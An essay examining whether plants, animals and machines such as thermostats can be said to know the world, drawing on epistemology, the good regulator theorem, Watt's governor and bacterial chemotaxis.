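# Whether plants, animals and machines can know the world

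## The question, the argument and the terms

People say that an ant knows its way home when it gets back to its nest, that a geranium knows where the light is when it bends toward the window, and that a phone knows what time it is in Lisbon when it shows the right hour. They do behave in these ways, but it is less clear whether they literally know these things, or whether "knows" is only a quick way of saying that they behave as a knowing person would. That is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

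Scholars give very different answers. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) cites Trewavas, who insists that plants are literally intelligent, and Bray, who credits single cells with knowledge of their environment. The philosopher Donald Davidson, by contrast, argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. If knowledge requires belief, then an ant, which has no language, knows nothing. Okasha gives little weight to arguments of this kind, which rule animals out without first studying them. He thinks that evolutionary continuity and similarities between nervous systems are good reasons to think that some non-human animals have inner states like ours.

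### An argument from goals

One argument would settle the matter for plants, animals and machines together. Gordon Seidoh Worley (2026), in *Fundamental Uncertainty*, holds that people seek the truth because it helps them achieve their goals. In a draft chapter of the book, which he has since revised, he extended the thought to everything else that has goals. The draft argument runs roughly like this:

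1. Many things pursue goals, and they need not think in order to do so. Plants grow into the light because natural selection kept the ones that did.
2. All these goals have to be achieved in the same physical reality.
3. A more accurate picture of that reality is therefore generally useful, whatever the goal.
4. Anything with a feedback loop already has such a picture, if a tiny one. A sensor turns some part of the world into a signal, and the signal steers the system toward its goal. Taken alone, the signal is a changing voltage on a wire (Worley's example is an electric kettle) and means nothing. Inside the loop it is a small map.
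5. So plants, non-human animals and machines can know the truth, "at least up to their capacity for knowledge".

The truth in the last step is what Worley calls relative truth, a map of reality that serves somebody's or something's purposes. Absolute truth is reality as it is, and the map only points to it. He draws the distinction because he thinks certainty is impossible. He argues that any test of truth would itself need testing, so all knowledge ultimately rests on assumptions that people adopt because they work.

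The revised chapter seems to go further at the third step. *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction* (Krym, 2026), a review of the book, summarises the chapter as saying that successful steering toward any goal requires an accurate world model. A world model usually means a model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Saying that steering requires such a model is a much stronger claim than saying the model is generally useful, and many simple organisms and devices look like counterexamples.

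The qualification about capacity is very old. Boethius, a Roman statesman awaiting execution in about 524, wrote in book V of the *Consolation of Philosophy* that knowers grasp a thing according to their own nature, not the thing's. Sight takes in the roundness of a ball all at once from a distance, while touch has to follow the surface around. He ranked living things accordingly. Shellfish that cling to rocks have only sensation, animals that move about also have imagination, humans have reason, and God alone has an intelligence that takes in everything the lower powers grasp. Boethius used this principle to explain how God could foresee free actions without making them necessary. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave it its best-known form in the *Summa Theologiae*: the thing known is in the knower according to the mode of the knower.

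On this principle, an ant can know something about a stretch of ground without knowing it as a surveyor does. But the principle is about knowers and does not settle what counts as one. Boethius's ranking starts with shellfish and omits plants. Worley's qualification can also be read as true of anything at all, since even a brick would know the truth up to its capacity, which is zero. His conclusion has content only if one can investigate each system's capacity for knowledge, meaning what its senses, memory, flexibility and means of self-correction allow it to get right about the world.

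### Accuracy, models and knowledge

Worley's argument contains three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others: that accuracy is beneficial, that the system contains a model, and that the system knows something.

Even if a system would benefit from accuracy, it does not directly follow that the system is accurate. A field mouse would benefit greatly from an accurate picture of where the owls are tonight, but it may not have one. Still, natural selection or an engineer may supply accuracy if it is useful enough and requires few enough resources, so its usefulness gives some reason to expect accurate systems. The strength of that reason has to be measured, and biologists have made the measurements on creatures as small as bacteria.

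A model is an internal state or structure that corresponds to part of the world and can stand in for it when the system acts. Successful behaviour is weak evidence that a system has one. Okasha describes Portia, a hunting spider that appears to scan the terrain and then takes a detour around an obstacle, losing sight of its prey. Experiments suggest that the spider uses a much simpler method than planning a route, though an observer would naturally suppose it had planned one. It chooses its direction at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this rule of thumb happens to produce the most direct route. The surroundings thus provide much of the guidance that the spider would otherwise need from a stored map.

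A model does not guarantee knowledge either. Suppose the owner of a heating timer guesses the time after a power cut and happens to set its clock to the right minute. The clock corresponds to the time of day, and it stands in for the time of day when the timer switches the boiler on. Few people would say that the timer knows what time it is. Even people willing to credit machines with knowledge would be somewhat reluctant, because the clock is right only by luck.

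The draft chapter argues within a few sentences that the feedback loop gives the signal a meaning, that the meaning makes the signal a map, and that the map is knowledge. The argument depends most on this fourth step, which has the least support.

### What it is to have a goal

The first step also needs care, because a recent review quoted in *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on what "goal-directedness" means in biology. The broadest definition comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that Norbert Wiener and others founded in the 1940s. On this definition, a system is goal-directed if it tends toward some state and corrects its behaviour when something disturbs it on the way.

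In the 1970s the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two marks of such systems. They show plasticity, since they can reach the same end from different starting points and by different paths, and persistence, since internal adjustments keep them on course when outside conditions change. His example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. A marble in a bowl seems to qualify too, since it reaches the bottom from any starting point and rolls back when nudged. Nagel excluded it by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent of each other except through the way the system is organised. The force that returns the marble follows from its displacement by simple physics, whereas physics alone does not tie the state of the blood to the activity of the kidneys.

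Okasha calls this further requirement obscure and doubts that goal-directedness can be defined from behaviour alone. A salmon swims toward the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, so the goal cannot be just the state that the process reaches. He suggests that goal-directed processes may all involve an inner state that represents the goal, or that they may have nothing in common except their effect on human observers, who see purposes everywhere from an early age. A tadpole becoming a frog and a salmon finding its stream work in different ways, and understanding one does not help a biologist understand the other.

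The loose behavioural definition is still the better starting point for the question of knowledge. If having a goal meant having an inner representation of it, every goal-directed system would represent something by definition, and much of the conclusion of an argument from goals to knowledge would be built into its premise. The loose definition includes doubtful candidates, which a fair test needs.

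A goal can come from a designer or from a feedback loop in the thing itself. A toaster has the goal of browning bread only in the sense that its designer had that goal. It never checks the bread, so no loop steers toward brownness. A thermostat has its designer's goal too, but it also has a loop that senses the temperature and acts on it. Worley calls the designer's goal "purpose" and the loop's goal "telos". In living things, natural selection takes the designer's place. It has given them the overall purposes of survival and reproduction, which they pursue through many loops with more immediate goals.

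The philosopher Larry Wright used freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the course of the day, to show that these two kinds of goal can differ. He said the goal of the movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, which one can establish with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha agrees that the plankton respond mainly to light, but says the advantage that explains the behaviour is more likely escape from predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because in a tank with a lamp and no predators, the plankton would go on adjusting their depth and gain nothing by it. Whether they would then be wrong about anything depends on which goal sets the standard. They would be right about the light, but if the function of their inner state is to indicate danger, they would be wrong about that.

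This arrangement is probably the normal one in living things. Hill and colleagues give the example of blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptors for injury. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein that injury reliably exposes them to. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a marker, a physical thing that indicates when an action is needed, and they base their account of goal-directedness on the fact that such actions can be mistaken. For example, blood sometimes clots when it should not and blocks an artery. Most simple loops respond accurately to a marker, which is a very small part of reality, so Worley's claim that an accurate picture of reality is useful needs to specify what the picture is of.

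### What it is to know

Epistemologists usually begin from the view that knowledge is justified true belief. A woman knows that it is raining if she believes it is raining, she has good reason to believe it, and it is raining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, critics of this view were the first to state it, in the twentieth century, although people often present it as the view that philosophers held for most of history. The requirement of truth is the least controversial part. Someone who felt certain that Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 US presidential election did not know it, because Clinton lost.

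The requirement of justification has caused more trouble. If a man glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, his belief is true and he has a decent reason for it, but hardly anyone would say he knows the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases with this structure, and most philosophers concluded that justified true belief was not enough for knowledge. The requirement also seems too demanding for ants and geraniums, at least if justification means having reasons one could give.

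Reliabilism requires knowledge to come from a reliable process, and does not require the knower to have reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out the simplest version, in which a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process produced the belief, meaning a process that yields mostly true beliefs. Reading a stopped clock is not such a process. This view suits animals better than one that requires reasons, because a creature can rely on a reliable process without knowing why it is reliable. However, the definition still requires belief, so Davidson's objection still applies. A process is also reliable only over some range of circumstances. Judging fruit by its colour may work in one orchard and fail in the next, so anyone applying the definition has to specify which circumstances count.

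A third family of accounts starts from action. Robert Stalnaker proposed that knowing is having information and being able to use it to guide what one does. Gilbert Ryle had held a similar view. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, reads him as taking factual knowledge to be a capacity to get things right by acting or reacting in the light of what one knows. These accounts fit plants and machines most easily, perhaps too easily. A thermostat has information about the temperature and uses it to guide the one thing it does. If that is enough for knowledge, Worley's conclusion follows almost at once. If the same information must be able to guide many different actions, the thermostat does not qualify and the ant is an open case.

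### Whether usefulness can make something true

In *The Origin of Uncertainty* (2026), Worley sums up his book by saying that truth is grounded in usefulness, and that because usefulness depends on what people care about, truth is grounded in care.

Reviewers objected to Worley's claim that truth depends on what we care about. The pseudonymous TAG (2026) points out in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* that truth and usefulness are separate concepts. Anyone who keeps them separate and thinks a belief is true when it corresponds to the facts will find it hard to show that Worley's claim is right. The philosopher Gila Sher defends a careful version of the correspondence view in UC San Diego Today's *A Philosopher's Take on Truth*, where she says that human beings aim to know the world as it is and "not just what is practically useful". Krym accepts half of Worley's point, that what people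 know depends on where they direct their efforts, because their picture of the world becomes detailed there, but it does not follow that the truth itself depends on those efforts.

Worley gave TAG's review one of three prizes in an essay contest on the book, and wrote in *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest* (2026) that Krym's review had not changed his mind. Other readers side with Worley. The top-prize essay, *The Uncertainty That Matters Isn't Fundamental* (2026), accepts that truth is grounded in care.

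The critics have the stronger argument here, and Worley's own draft helps to show why. He expects different knowers to arrive at nearly the same map, because their maps all point to one reality and an accurate map serves every goal best. That makes sense only if a map's accuracy depends on reality and not on the goal. A walker's map shows footpaths and a geologist's map shows the rock beneath them because the maps have different purposes, but a map's purpose doesn't affect where the footpaths are.

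Worley's case for plants, animals and machines survives the objection because it does not need the stronger claim that usefulness is truth. If that claim held, every thriving organism would have the truth about whatever it was thriving on. Without it, success is only evidence of accuracy, and sometimes poor evidence, since some theorists argue that natural selection can favour false perceptions over true ones. TAG does accept that usefulness shows one kind of knowledge, because it is almost true by definition that whoever can do a thing knows how to do it. In that sense the ant plainly knows how to get home, but it takes more to establish that the ant also knows where home is.

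### Five questions

Accounts of knowledge differ on the roles of belief and reasons. No experiment on an ant will settle which account is right, but experiments can do much to answer narrower questions.

1. Does the system's state carry information about the world? Carried information is a statistical link between the state of the system and the state of the world, and the usual measure of it is mutual information, in bits. Suppose that a pond is equally likely to be warm or cold, and that a cell living in it has an internal switch with two positions. If the position always matches the pond, the switch carries one bit. If it is wrong one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if it is right only half the time, none. A switch that is always wrong also carries a full bit, because one could read the temperature off it by reversing the answer. Carrying information is therefore not yet being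 right.

2. Does the system use the information? The rings of an old oak carry information about the rainfall of past centuries. Climate scientists use it and the oak, as far as anyone can tell, does not. For Stalnaker this question matters most, since information that can guide nothing is not knowledge on his account.

3. Can the state be wrong? A narrow ring in a wet year is not an error on the part of the oak. It only shows that something else, such as an insect attack, slowed the growth. A representation is different, because it is an internal state whose job is to indicate something, and so it can be right or wrong. When it is wrong by the standard that its own job sets, it is a misrepresentation. If nothing in a system could count as a misrepresentation, there is not much sense in saying that the system has got hold of a truth.

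4. Can the information serve new goals? Flexibility is the ability to use the same information for goals or situations other than the one in which the system acquired it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test of something close to this. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat goes on pressing, the behaviour is habit. If it stops, what it learned about the lever answers to what it now wants. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, gives a human case: someone who grew up without technology learns to use a search engine, and from then on finds it easier to get food, housing and health care. He adds that the same lesson would leave her worse off in a world where search engines gave false answers.

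5. Can the system check the state, or revise it? A person who doubts the clock on the wall can look at another one. The philosopher Ernest Sosa reserves the name "reflective knowledge" for cases in which the knower also has a view of why her belief is trustworthy, but there are humbler forms of checking, such as comparing two senses or learning from a failed attempt. A simple control loop has none of them. It acts on the world until its sensor gives the right reading, and if the sensor drifts, nothing in the loop corrects the sensor.

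## Whether a thermostat needs a model of the room

A control loop of the kind Worley describes has four parts. The sensor responds to some quantity in the world, the controller compares that response with a target, the actuator acts according to the comparison, and the controlled process is the part of the world that the actuator changes. In Worley's kettle, the sensor is a small thermometer, the controller is the mechanism that opens the power switch when the water boils, the actuator is the switch, and the controlled process is the water and the heating element. The loop is closed because the thermometer measures the same water that the element heats.

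The kettle is a slightly odd example because it acts only once. If someone adds cold water before it boils, the element stays on longer and the water still boils, but once the switch has opened, the kettle does not respond as the water cools. A thermostat keeps correcting the room's temperature. An old-fashioned wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other. The bending strip opens or closes an electrical contact, and a dial sets how far it has to bend. The strip is the sensor and, together with the contact, also the controller. The furnace is the actuator, and the air in the room is the controlled process.

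The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above the setting, turns it on one degree below, and leaves it as it is in between. If the thermostat is set to 20° and the room is at exactly 20°, the heat may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. The switch therefore stores one bit about the past. It stores nothing about the weather, the size of the room or the power of the furnace, but the thermostat still keeps a house comfortable all winter. This appears to refute the claim that successful control requires an accurate world model, although a well-known theorem seems to prove something very close to that claim.

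### The good regulator theorem

Engineers often build a model of a system before they design a controller for it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that this step is necessary. They also concluded that because the brain regulates its owner's survival, it must model its environment.

Their set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's response, and its policy is the set of probabilities p(R|S) of making each response in each state. Z = ψ(R, S) is the outcome, which the response and the state together determine. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the thermostat as the standard example. S is the outdoor temperature, R is what the thermostat does in response, and Z is the room temperature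 that results.

Conant and Ashby measure failure by the entropy of the outcomes in bits, H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂ 1/p(z). Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied and more evenly spread. A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Z). The measure doesn't depend on which outcome the regulator produces, so a thermostat that reliably held a living room at 350°F would get a perfect score. Harwood therefore treats low entropy as necessary but not sufficient for good regulation.

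A small table shows how the theorem works. Suppose that freezing, mild and hot days are equally likely, and that a heating and cooling unit can do one of three things. Each entry is the room temperature that results from one action on one kind of day.

| Response | Freezing day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20° | 30° | 40° |
| Do nothing | 10° | 20° | 30° |
| Cool | 0° | 10° | 20° |

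A unit that does nothing leaves the room at 10°, 20° and 30° equally often, so the entropy of its temperature is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A better unit does nothing on mild days and cools on hot ones, but on freezing days it picks at random between heating and doing nothing. The room is then at 20° five times in six and at 10° one time in six, which gives 0.65 bits. The random choice is a mistake, because if the unit always heated on freezing days, the room would always be at 20° and the entropy would be zero.

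The best policy is now to heat the room when it is freezing, do nothing when it is mild, and cool it when it is hot, so each state of the system has exactly one response. Mathematically, this policy is a mapping h from the set of states S to the set of responses R, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. Their theorem is that the responses of the simplest optimal regulator are related to the system's states by such a mapping.

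The general proof works the same way. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. One of these outcomes is at least as probable overall as the other. Shifting some probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one makes the distribution more uneven, which always lowers the entropy. The regulator was therefore not optimal, so in each state an optimal regulator must make only responses that lead to a single outcome. It may still choose at random among responses that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard that randomness as unnecessary complexity. Replacing it with one response per state leaves a mapping from states to responses.

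### Why the result is weaker than its slogan

The theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby say that some optimal regulators are not models, and that these are merely more complicated than necessary. A bigger problem is what counts as a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a piece of mathematics.

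His main complaint is that the regulator in the proof has perfect information. The policy p(R|S) depends directly on the true state of the system, so the regulator never has to work out what that state is. A device that copied its input to its output would qualify as a model of that input.

The mapping can also send many states to one response. Suppose the house has such thick stone walls that the room stays at 20° in any weather, even if the unit does nothing. The simplest optimal regulator then does nothing every day. Doing nothing in every state is still a mapping from states to responses, so this regulator is a model of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense. Harwood thinks it makes no sense to call such a regulator a model, and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that on its own has little to do with models.

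Conant and Ashby's framework allows the regulator to have memory, but the proof doesn't require it. The list of weathers and responses also doesn't have to exist inside the unit, as a model in the ordinary sense would. It may be only a description of what the unit does.

A real wall thermostat falls short even of the regulator in the table, because it measures the temperature of the room and not the weather. Conant and Ashby call this error control, as opposed to control by the cause of the disturbance. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools, a response that can start only after the blood has cooled. But when experimenters drive icy air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They argue that error control always leaves some variation in the outcome,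 whereas control by the cause can in principle remove all of it.

This part of the paper supports Worley's argument. A heating system with a second sensor outdoors can start before the room gets cold, so information about more of the world helps it regulate the room's temperature better. But the information improves regulation of only that one temperature, and this doesn't show that the system needs it, since most households manage without a second sensor.

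### When a regulator has to keep a model

Wentworth's repair is to find conditions under which a regulator must have a model inside it. He first gives the regulator incomplete evidence about the system's state instead of the true state itself. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state given the evidence and chosen its response based on those probabilities alone. This is an improvement, but it doesn't establish whether the regulator actually calculates them.

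The next change, which is the important one, is that the evidence arrives in two rounds. After the first round, the regulator stores some information, which Wentworth calls M, and loses access to the original evidence. The second round determines which task, or "game", it faces. The regulator must respond using only M and the second-round evidence. Storage uses resources, so M has to be as small as it can be without harming performance in any game that might come up.

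Suppose a caretaker reads a detailed weather report in the morning, may keep only a short note, and learns in the afternoon what the job is. If the job is always to set the heating, the note need only be "heat", "cool" or "nothing". But if it might instead be to cover the seedlings against frost, hang out the washing or tie down the awning, the note has to record the chances of frost, rain and wind. With enough possible jobs, the caretaker has to write down every feature of the forecast that could matter to any of them.

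In the proof, if two pieces of evidence lead to the same probabilities for the state of the system, the best play is the same in every game, so storing the difference between them would waste space. If they lead to different probabilities, then by assumption the best play differs in at least one game, so M must store them differently. The contents of M therefore match the possible sets of probabilities one to one. This makes M equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign after seeing the evidence.

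That is a model in a much fuller sense, and Wentworth gives four conditions for it. The regulator must decide optimally, it must carry information forward to a later decision, it must store as little as possible, and the later tasks must be varied enough to make every difference in the probabilities matter. Few real systems meet the first condition exactly. The fourth is the most useful for comparing real systems, and a theorem about artificial agents with many goals relies on a similar idea. A thermostat has only one task, and its sensor can measure the temperature it needs at any moment, so Wentworth's result doesn't imply that it must keep a model of anything.

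### The steam engine governor

Critics of mental representation often cite James Watt's device for regulating a steam engine. An engine that drives several looms slows down when a worker connects another one and speeds up when the boiler pressure rises, but weavers need it to run steadily. Watt's device has a vertical spindle that turns in proportion to the speed of the flywheel. Two hinged arms with metal balls on the ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

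In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this governor with an imaginary computer doing the same job. The computer would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the pressure needed and how far to turn the valve, turn the valve, and start again. It would contain symbols for the speed and the pressure. Watt's governor doesn't follow these steps, and van Gelder argued that it contains no representations either. He suggested that a brain might work in a similar way, without representations.

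The obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder had four objections to this, and Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers each of them. One was that nobody mentions representations when explaining how the governor works. Bechtel says that everyone relies on the idea without using the word: the flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that could. Another was that the angle does not represent the speed merely because the two are correlated. Bechtel agrees, but on his account the angle is a representation because the valve uses it.

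Van Gelder also denied that angle and speed are properly correlated, and a little mechanics shows what he had in mind. The arms obey the equation

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r is friction. The three terms are the outward swing, the pull of gravity and the drag at the hinges. When the arms are raised and steady, θ′ and θ″ are zero and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). Each speed then has exactly one angle. While the speed is changing, however, the arms lag behind, and they are already moving the valve. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late, and partly wrong, and still be a representation.

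Van Gelder's last objection, which he thought the deepest, was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand in for another while also helping to change it.

Bechtel's argument is the stronger one, but it establishes only a modest claim. The arms stand in for one quantity, and only while it is acting on them. They cannot stand in for an absent engine or predict anything. It is even somewhat unclear which quantity they stand in for. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that, contrary to most textbook accounts, the governor does not hold the speed constant. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must open wider. This requires the arms to sit lower, which they do only when the engine runs slightly slower. Weinberger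 prefers to say that the governor matches the steam to the load. If the boiler pressure is steady, the angle of the arms therefore carries information about both load and speed, and only Watt's purpose for the arms could settle which one the angle represents.

The governor is a good counterexample to the claim that steering requires a world model, but a poor one to the weaker claim that steering involves some inner state that corresponds to part of the world.

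### Beliefs that an observer supplies

A more recent theorem, from Virgo, Biehl and colleagues' *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), covers all successful regulators, including those that seem to have no model. It does so by changing what it means to have a model. Conant and Ashby held that a regulator had a model if its actions matched the system's states. Virgo and colleagues instead say that a system has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that the system updates as information comes in.

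The set-up is a machine connected to an environment. At each step the machine's state determines its action, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the machine's state changes in response. An observer labels some combined states of machine and environment as good. The machine is a good regulator if the good states include a non-empty set that the machine and environment never leave once they are in it.

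Suppose McCarthy's thermostat is set to 20° in a room that warms by one degree a minute with the heat on and cools by one degree a minute with it off, and the observer counts anything from 19° to 21° as good. The thermostat and the room repeat the same four combined states indefinitely: heat on at 19°, on at 20°, off at 21° and off at 20°. The temperature always stays within the good range, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

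The observer can now assign each state of the thermostat a belief, consisting of the temperatures that occur with that state during the cycle. When the heat is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19° or 20°, and when it is off, that the room is at 20° or 21°. These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Someone who knew that the heat was on and the room was at 19° or 20° would expect 20° or 21° a minute later. If the sensor then registers 21°, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief, that the room is at 20° or 21°, is true. A careful reasoner would have concluded that the room was at exactly 21°, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget some of what it could have inferred, as long as it never rules out the truth.

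They prove that a machine is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof is short because the two descriptions are the same condition written in two ways.

The theorem covers everything that regulates, including some unlikely things. Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one belief, that the world is in a state in which the door stays open. This belief never changes, and they call this kind of model trivial. A detective who rules out suspects as clues come in is at the other extreme, since the beliefs attributed to her would follow what she actually knows about the case. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, although it has two beliefs and switches between them at the right times.

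The observer chooses where the machine ends and the environment begins, what the machine is trying to do, and which set of states counts as its way of succeeding. Virgo and colleagues accept that other choices would give the same machine different beliefs, but they say the choice isn't arbitrary, because the pattern that makes an interpretation possible is a real feature of the machine's behaviour.

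This fits Worley's claim that a signal becomes a map only within a loop, because the beliefs come from the machine and its surroundings together. If the room had a broken window, the same thermostat would leave the cycle and the interpretation would fail. But the theorem also assigns beliefs to doorstops, so it can't show that a loop produces knowledge. Using it to argue that would require saying how far from trivial a model must be, which Virgo and colleagues leave open.

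### Three beliefs and a piece of iron

McCarthy attributed three beliefs to the thermostat decades earlier, and more directly: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. He wrote that it had no opinion about whether the heat was on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and that it did not understand the concept of "too cold". Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the same three beliefs in reply. Searle gave this as his favourite example of an exaggerated claim about machines, and said he admired McCarthy's courage.

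McCarthy admitted that he was partly being provocative, but he also set out when a machine can be said to have beliefs. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought the benefit modest for a single thermostat, because anyone can understand the mechanism. It is greater for thermostats in general, because the same three beliefs describe them all, however they measure temperature. He also preferred to ascribe the fewest beliefs that would account for the behaviour, which means none for a stone, since it does nothing that needs explaining.

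When the upstairs of his house was too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither was at fault. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve had stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed, since nothing in it registered whether its actions worked.

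McCarthy also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He was willing to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone fix it. Worley would have to disagree, since cutting the wires breaks the loop, and on his account the signal is then meaningless again. They differ because McCarthy's standard is what is useful to the person describing the machine, while Worley's is what the signal does for the machine's own goal.

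The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. He called this taking the intentional stance, and he thought there was no further fact about whether the thing really has beliefs. He included the thermostat, but he also explained why its beliefs have so little content. He noted that the same control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism ties its states to heat in particular. A system with more senses and more ways of acting fits far fewer situations, so an observer can say much more definitely what its states are about.

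Robert Brandom, a philosopher in the tradition of Wilfrid Sellars, thinks that all of this leaves out what matters most, the practice of giving and asking for reasons. He agrees that knowing the world requires responding differently to different conditions, but a chunk of iron does that too, since it rusts in some environments and not in others. If reliable response were enough for knowledge, the iron would know when it was damp. Unlike the iron, a person who reports that it is damp commits herself to other claims, such as that the washing will not dry, and can be asked to defend what she said.

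In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom allows that someone can sometimes know a thing without having reasons for believing it. He imagines an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery at a glance but doesn't trust her eye and always waits for the laboratory tests. Her colleagues have noticed that she is nearly always right, and he thinks they can properly say that she knew before the results came back. But he regards such cases as exceptions, possible only among people who have reasons for most of what they believe, which excludes a thermostat because it has no reasons for anything.

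The example of iron is an effective reply to anyone who thinks reliable response is sufficient for knowledge. It is less effective against Worley, who requires a loop with a goal, because rusting does not steer the iron toward anything. Aluminium is a harder case for him. It grows a thin skin of oxide that seals it from the air, and if someone scratches it, the skin grows back and stops. This looks like a disturbance and a correction, but few people would say the metal knows it has been scratched. Nagel's extra requirement would exclude aluminium, along with the marble in the bowl, because simple chemistry ties the scratch to the repair. The thermostat meets that requirement, because no law of nature makes a furnace start when a strip of metal bends, and the two are connected only by wiring that somebody installed.

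So the thermostat, unlike iron and aluminium, has a state that carries information about temperature, in a device organised to use it. This is still very little. If the owner puts a lamp under the thermostat, the strip warms, the heat stays off and the room gets cold. Nothing has gone wrong by the standard of the loop's own goal, which is to keep the strip at a certain temperature. The thermostat is wrong about the room only by the standard of the job that people gave it.

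## What information is worth to a bacterium

The value of accurate information is easier to judge for a bacterium than for a thermostat, because a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way may starve, while a thermostat can fail at the job people gave it without being harmed. Biologists have measured some of this value, most often in *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long that swims by rotating a bundle of thin filaments. It moves toward sugars and amino acids, a behaviour that biologists call chemotaxis.

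E. coli alternates between runs, in which it swims roughly straight for about a second, and tumbles, in which it spins briefly and ends up facing a more or less random direction. When an attractive chemical becomes more concentrated along its path, it tumbles less often, so its runs toward the source last longer on average than its runs away. Over many runs it drifts up the gradient without ever steering toward the source. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* notes that "chemokinesis" would be the more accurate word for this, but "chemotaxis" remains the usual term.

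The cell therefore has to respond to whether the concentration is rising. It does this by comparing the present concentration with that of a moment ago, which requires a memory. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains that the cell is too small to compare its front end with its back end, because random collisions with water molecules turn it around before it could get a reliable difference.

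The memory depends on receptors on the cell's surface and an attached enzyme called CheA. Active CheA sends a chemical signal to the motors that makes the cell tumble. When more attractant binds to the receptors, CheA's activity drops within a fraction of a second and the cell keeps running. A slower process then adjusts the receptors until CheA returns to its usual activity, even if the concentration stays high. This takes roughly ten seconds, so the adjustment lags behind changes in concentration and serves as a record of the recent past. CheA's activity depends on the difference between that record and how much attractant is binding now, so in a uniform solution, whether weak or strong, the cell tumbles at its ordinary rate.

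### How much a cell finds out

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) set out to measure how much information E. coli gets in this way and to test whether more would help it climb the gradient faster. They could not use the mutual information between a cell's movements and the concentration around it, because the cell's swimming changes that concentration. Even a cell with no working receptors meets more attractant when it happens to swim up the gradient. They instead used the transfer entropy rate, which counts only the information that flows from the concentration to the behaviour. It measures how much the history of the signal improves a prediction of what the cell does next, beyond what the cell's past behaviour already predicts.

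They first derived the fastest climb that any given information rate allows:

v/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · I / 12D)

Here v is the average speed up the gradient, v₀ is the swimming speed, I is the information rate in bits per second, and D measures how quickly random collisions turn the cell. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell tumbles, and is 0.531 for a typical cell. A cell with no information cannot climb, but a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6% of the swimming speed. Because the climbing speed grows with the square root of the information rate, climbing twice as fast takes four times the information.

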